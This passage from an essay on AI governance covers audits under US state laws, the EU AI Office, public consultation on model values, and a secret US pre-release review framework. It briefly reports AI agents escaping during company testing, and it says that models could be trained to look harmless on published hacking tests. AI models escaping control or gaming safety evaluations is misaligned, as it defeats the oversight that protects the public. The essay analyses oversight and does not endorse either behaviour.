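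Illinois revived the idea of an audit by requiring each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. The auditor can read unredacted versions of documents that the public sees only in redacted form, although the developer may forbid note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

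An outside audit partly solves the problem of companies assessing themselves, but the auditor checks only whether the company has complied with the law, so a company could pass by following a lax framework. Latham & Watkins also expect a shortage of auditors, since financial auditors seldom understand AI safety and many safety researchers lack auditing experience or enough independence. Capitol News Illinois reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough, though Latham & Watkins list no audit requirement there.

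This gives ordinary people few ways to object. In California, anyone can report an incident, but only the attorney general can sue. The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

### What Europe can do

In the European Union, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test models and order changes. People can send it complaints about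 AI systems it supervises, and employees of AI companies can report violations confidentially.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining these powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. According to Euronews, both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office thought these insufficient (described in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By late November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been and how each company had changed its safety practices in response.

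Some lawyers doubt that the act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during testing. If they are right, Europe can regulate the models companies sell but may have little power over the ones they keep internal, which are sometimes far more capable. California does receive a confidential summary of the risks from internal models.

The AI Office also depends heavily on what companies tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from three campaign groups that want officials to verify companies' claims about computing and test results, and to be ready to take models off the market. That would require more staff, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites an estimate that the AI Office needs at least 160 people for general-purpose models by 2030.

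The EU has postponed other parts of the act, but not the rules for general-purpose models. Many systems that the act classes as high-risk have until December 2027 or later to comply, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### Asking people how a model should behave

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI to ask the public what values a model should have. They recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

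Polis sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions. The researchers kept statements that both groups supported, merged duplicates and rewrote the rest as a constitution. About half of its ideas matched those in Anthropic's own constitution. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and accessibility, and more often described behaviour to aim for than behaviour to avoid.

The researchers then trained two small models in the same way, one on each constitution. The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard test, though the two had similar political leanings. These results suggest that developers can use public input without making a model worse.

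But the method leaves out whatever participants disagree about. They split over whether an AI should put the common good above individual liberty, so neither view went into the constitution. Elections and parliaments exist largely to settle such disagreements. Anthropic's staff also chose the method and decided what to do with the result. In March 2024, they added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution. Staff again led the writing of the January 2026 version.

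In 2023, OpenAI gave $100,000 to each of ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to design democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In August 2025 it published the results of its own exercise, in which more than 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. OpenAI compared their rankings with what its Model Spec implied, found that they mostly agreed, and changed the document in some places where they didn't. Participants were more permissive than OpenAI about political content tailored to particular users, but OpenAI declined to loosen its rules because it feared large-scale manipulation. That was probably wise, but it shows that the participants were only advisers. OpenAI can also drop anything they contributed, because it can rewrite the whole Model Spec, as it did in October 2026.

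Taiwan's government gave a similar exercise more influence. In 2024 its digital ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 people to discuss fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. Participants wanted platforms to verify advertisers and to be partly liable for victims' losses. That July the legislature passed a law along those lines. Ministers may have wanted the law anyway, but legislators could bind the platforms, which no company survey can do.

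### Is more participation the answer?

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks people should be wary of all this. In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, which appeared online in January 2022, he gives five objections to involving more of the public in more decisions about AI:

1. Many decisions about AI don't need democratic approval. A law does, because the state forces people to obey it, but most software doesn't coerce anyone.
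2. Legislatures, agencies and courts already govern much of what AI does. If a bank's program discriminates against borrowers, for example, lending law applies whether or not the program uses AI.
3. Participation takes time and money, so people with little of either will have less influence.
4. Participants can overlook moral problems, and a popular decision can still treat a minority badly.
5. Participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to call for it.

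Himmelreich wants to make the agencies that carry out collective decisions more democratic, for instance by having them explain themselves better, and does not want engineers to rule. His position is a strong argument against holding a citizens' panel about every chatbot's tone. His objection about existing institutions was weaker for frontier models, because when he wrote, ten months before ChatGPT, no agency was responsible for deciding whether one was safe to release. His objection about coercion also fits frontier models poorly, since nobody can opt out of the effects of an escaped model. But his remedy suits them, and an AI Office with enough staff to check companies' claims would probably do more for Europeans than another survey.

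In the *Science* editorial *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* (2025), computer scientist Chinasa Okolo suggests building public interest AI, which she presents as the inverse of accelerationism. Its developers would try to serve public values instead of only private interests, and would be democratically accountable for the results.

In September 2025, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model they trained on a public supercomputer. They also published its training data and methods, so outsiders can check how it works far more easily than they can with Claude or ChatGPT.

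SB 53 takes a small step in the same direction. It would have a 14-person group plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. Four members would come from universities and other research institutions, three from labour organisations and three from groups such as consumer advocates, and four would be technical experts. Engineers would hold seats but not a majority. However, the plan takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

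Public interest AI gives people an alternative to private companies, which many of them may want. By 2022, companies had released all but three of the dozens of important models that Stanford's AI Index tracked (Chesterman 2025, *Silicon Sovereigns*). But a public model does not restrain private ones, so even an excellent Swiss model would not protect anyone if OpenAI released something dangerous. Apertus, the Swiss public model, is also much less capable than the best commercial models, and Swiss taxpayers would have to spend far more to catch up.

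### Government control behind closed doors

The US government has shown that it can restrain private developers, but not in a way the public can follow. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told the national security agencies to build a secret benchmark of how well AI models can hack. According to Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the agencies would also design a framework under which developers could ask whether an unreleased model was powerful enough to need review, and give the government access to it. A review can take up to 30 days. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* quotes a clause saying the order does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

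Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released. The company had to withdraw its two most advanced models altogether and could not restore them until 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic. OpenAI then limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) concluded that the voluntary programme had become licensing in practice, as its writer had predicted.

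Security officials may have had good reasons, but nobody outside could judge them. Anthropic was then in court against the same administration over the Pentagon's supply chain designation. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raised the suspicion that officials were punishing a company they disliked. Published criteria would have helped either side show that it was right.

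The Trump administration finished its framework for reviewing AI models before release at the end of July but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the two sides agreed on a narrower list of documents. On 30 October the government refused to release any of them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the 30 records came to 60 pages, including the seven-page framework. Protect Democracy had also asked which laws authorised the government to run the scheme.

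Some secrecy is reasonable, because if the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to look harmless on them and criminals might learn from them. But officials could say who makes the decision, what the threshold for danger is, and how a company can appeal without revealing the tests. A critic in the LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* adds that most employees of AI companies have no security clearance, so even they may not know how the review works.

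Democratic oversight means that elected bodies, courts and the public can demand reasons for a decision and change it. Voters elected Trump, so the government has a better claim to stop a model's release than Anthropic's managers have to approve it. But voters can't judge how an official uses that power if they don't know the rules. Congress could still demand the framework, and a judge could order its disclosure. For now, the companies that took part know more about how the government regulates them than the public it is meant to protect does.

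### Could oversight be a distraction?

Even open rules may overlook who is gaining power over AI. In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) argue that many attempts to hold AI companies to account, including some by well-meaning critics, are "decoys". They draw attention to the details of the technology and away from the investors and executives who are gaining control over money, chips and data centres. Decoys can also help these investors and executives by making their plans look inevitable and well supervised.

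Their examples include most of the arrangements described here. They think inviting affected communities to help design AI recruits them into a future that somebody else has chosen. They complain that the AI Act leaves companies to assess many of their own risks. They also point to Sam Altman's 2023 request for an agency to license AI developers, because powerful companies that help write the rules can keep out newcomers. They would prefer stronger antitrust enforcement, higher taxes on capital gains and fewer tax loopholes. They have some praise for Europe's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest technology companies treat other businesses.

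This describes the company surveys rather well. The people who voted on Polis could influence what Claude said, but not whether Anthropic trained a more powerful model or who owned the company. Consultation is less likely to be a decoy if the people consulted can veto the company's decisions.

Vertesi and colleagues stretch the idea too far, however. They think participation, regulation, safety research and criticism can all strengthen the industry, but they offer no clear way to tell when one of these has weakened it instead. Their remedies also leave out safety testing. If regulators broke a large AI company into four, each part would have less power, but that alone wouldn't make any of their models safe, and somebody would still have to test them.

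### Which arrangements meet the accelerationists' objections?

Vertesi and colleagues have little sympathy for effective accelerationists, but both worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this happens often. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million but only 0.05% for one earning $10 billion, which might accept the cost to keep rivals small.

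The state laws limit the risk of large companies using regulation against smaller competitors fairly well, because the most expensive duties start at $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company that trains a very large model still has to publish a short report and disclose serious incidents, but it doesn't need an auditor. SB 53's history suggests a different kind of capture, in which companies weaken a rule, and they may find this easier than turning it against competitors. Anthropic supported the bill, while several industry groups opposed it or demanded amendments, according to a California Assembly analysis. The bill was weakened, but the record doesn't show who won each concession.

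Accelerationists also object to delay. The state laws cause little, because a developer can publish its report on the day it releases the model and the audits come afterwards. Europe doesn't require approval before release either. The federal review can take 30 days, and the June order kept Anthropic's models off the market for nearly three weeks after their release. Getting a formal licence could take much longer.

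Effective accelerationists' objection to centralised power applies most strongly to the federal framework, in which a few officials in one branch of government decide in secret. Disclosure laws instead give information to several states, journalists and rival companies. The EU's AI Office is more centralised than disclosure laws are, but a company can challenge its fines at the Court of Justice.

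Disclosure and audits meet all three objections reasonably well, but they give the public the least power to change things. Legal liability, Buterin's first choice, would let injured people sue without giving any official the power to approve models. However, it works badly for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

A power to block dangerous models would protect people better against such disasters, and legislators could design it to limit the harms that accelerationists fear. They could publish the standard a model must meet, keep only the detailed tests secret, and apply the rule only to models above a high threshold. Testers should not depend on the developer for future work. If officials did not decide by a short deadline, the company could go ahead, and if they blocked the model, they would have to give reasons that a court could review. Verdon would reject even this,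 but such a law would protect an accelerationist who mainly fears corrupt officials better than a seven-page framework that the public can't read.
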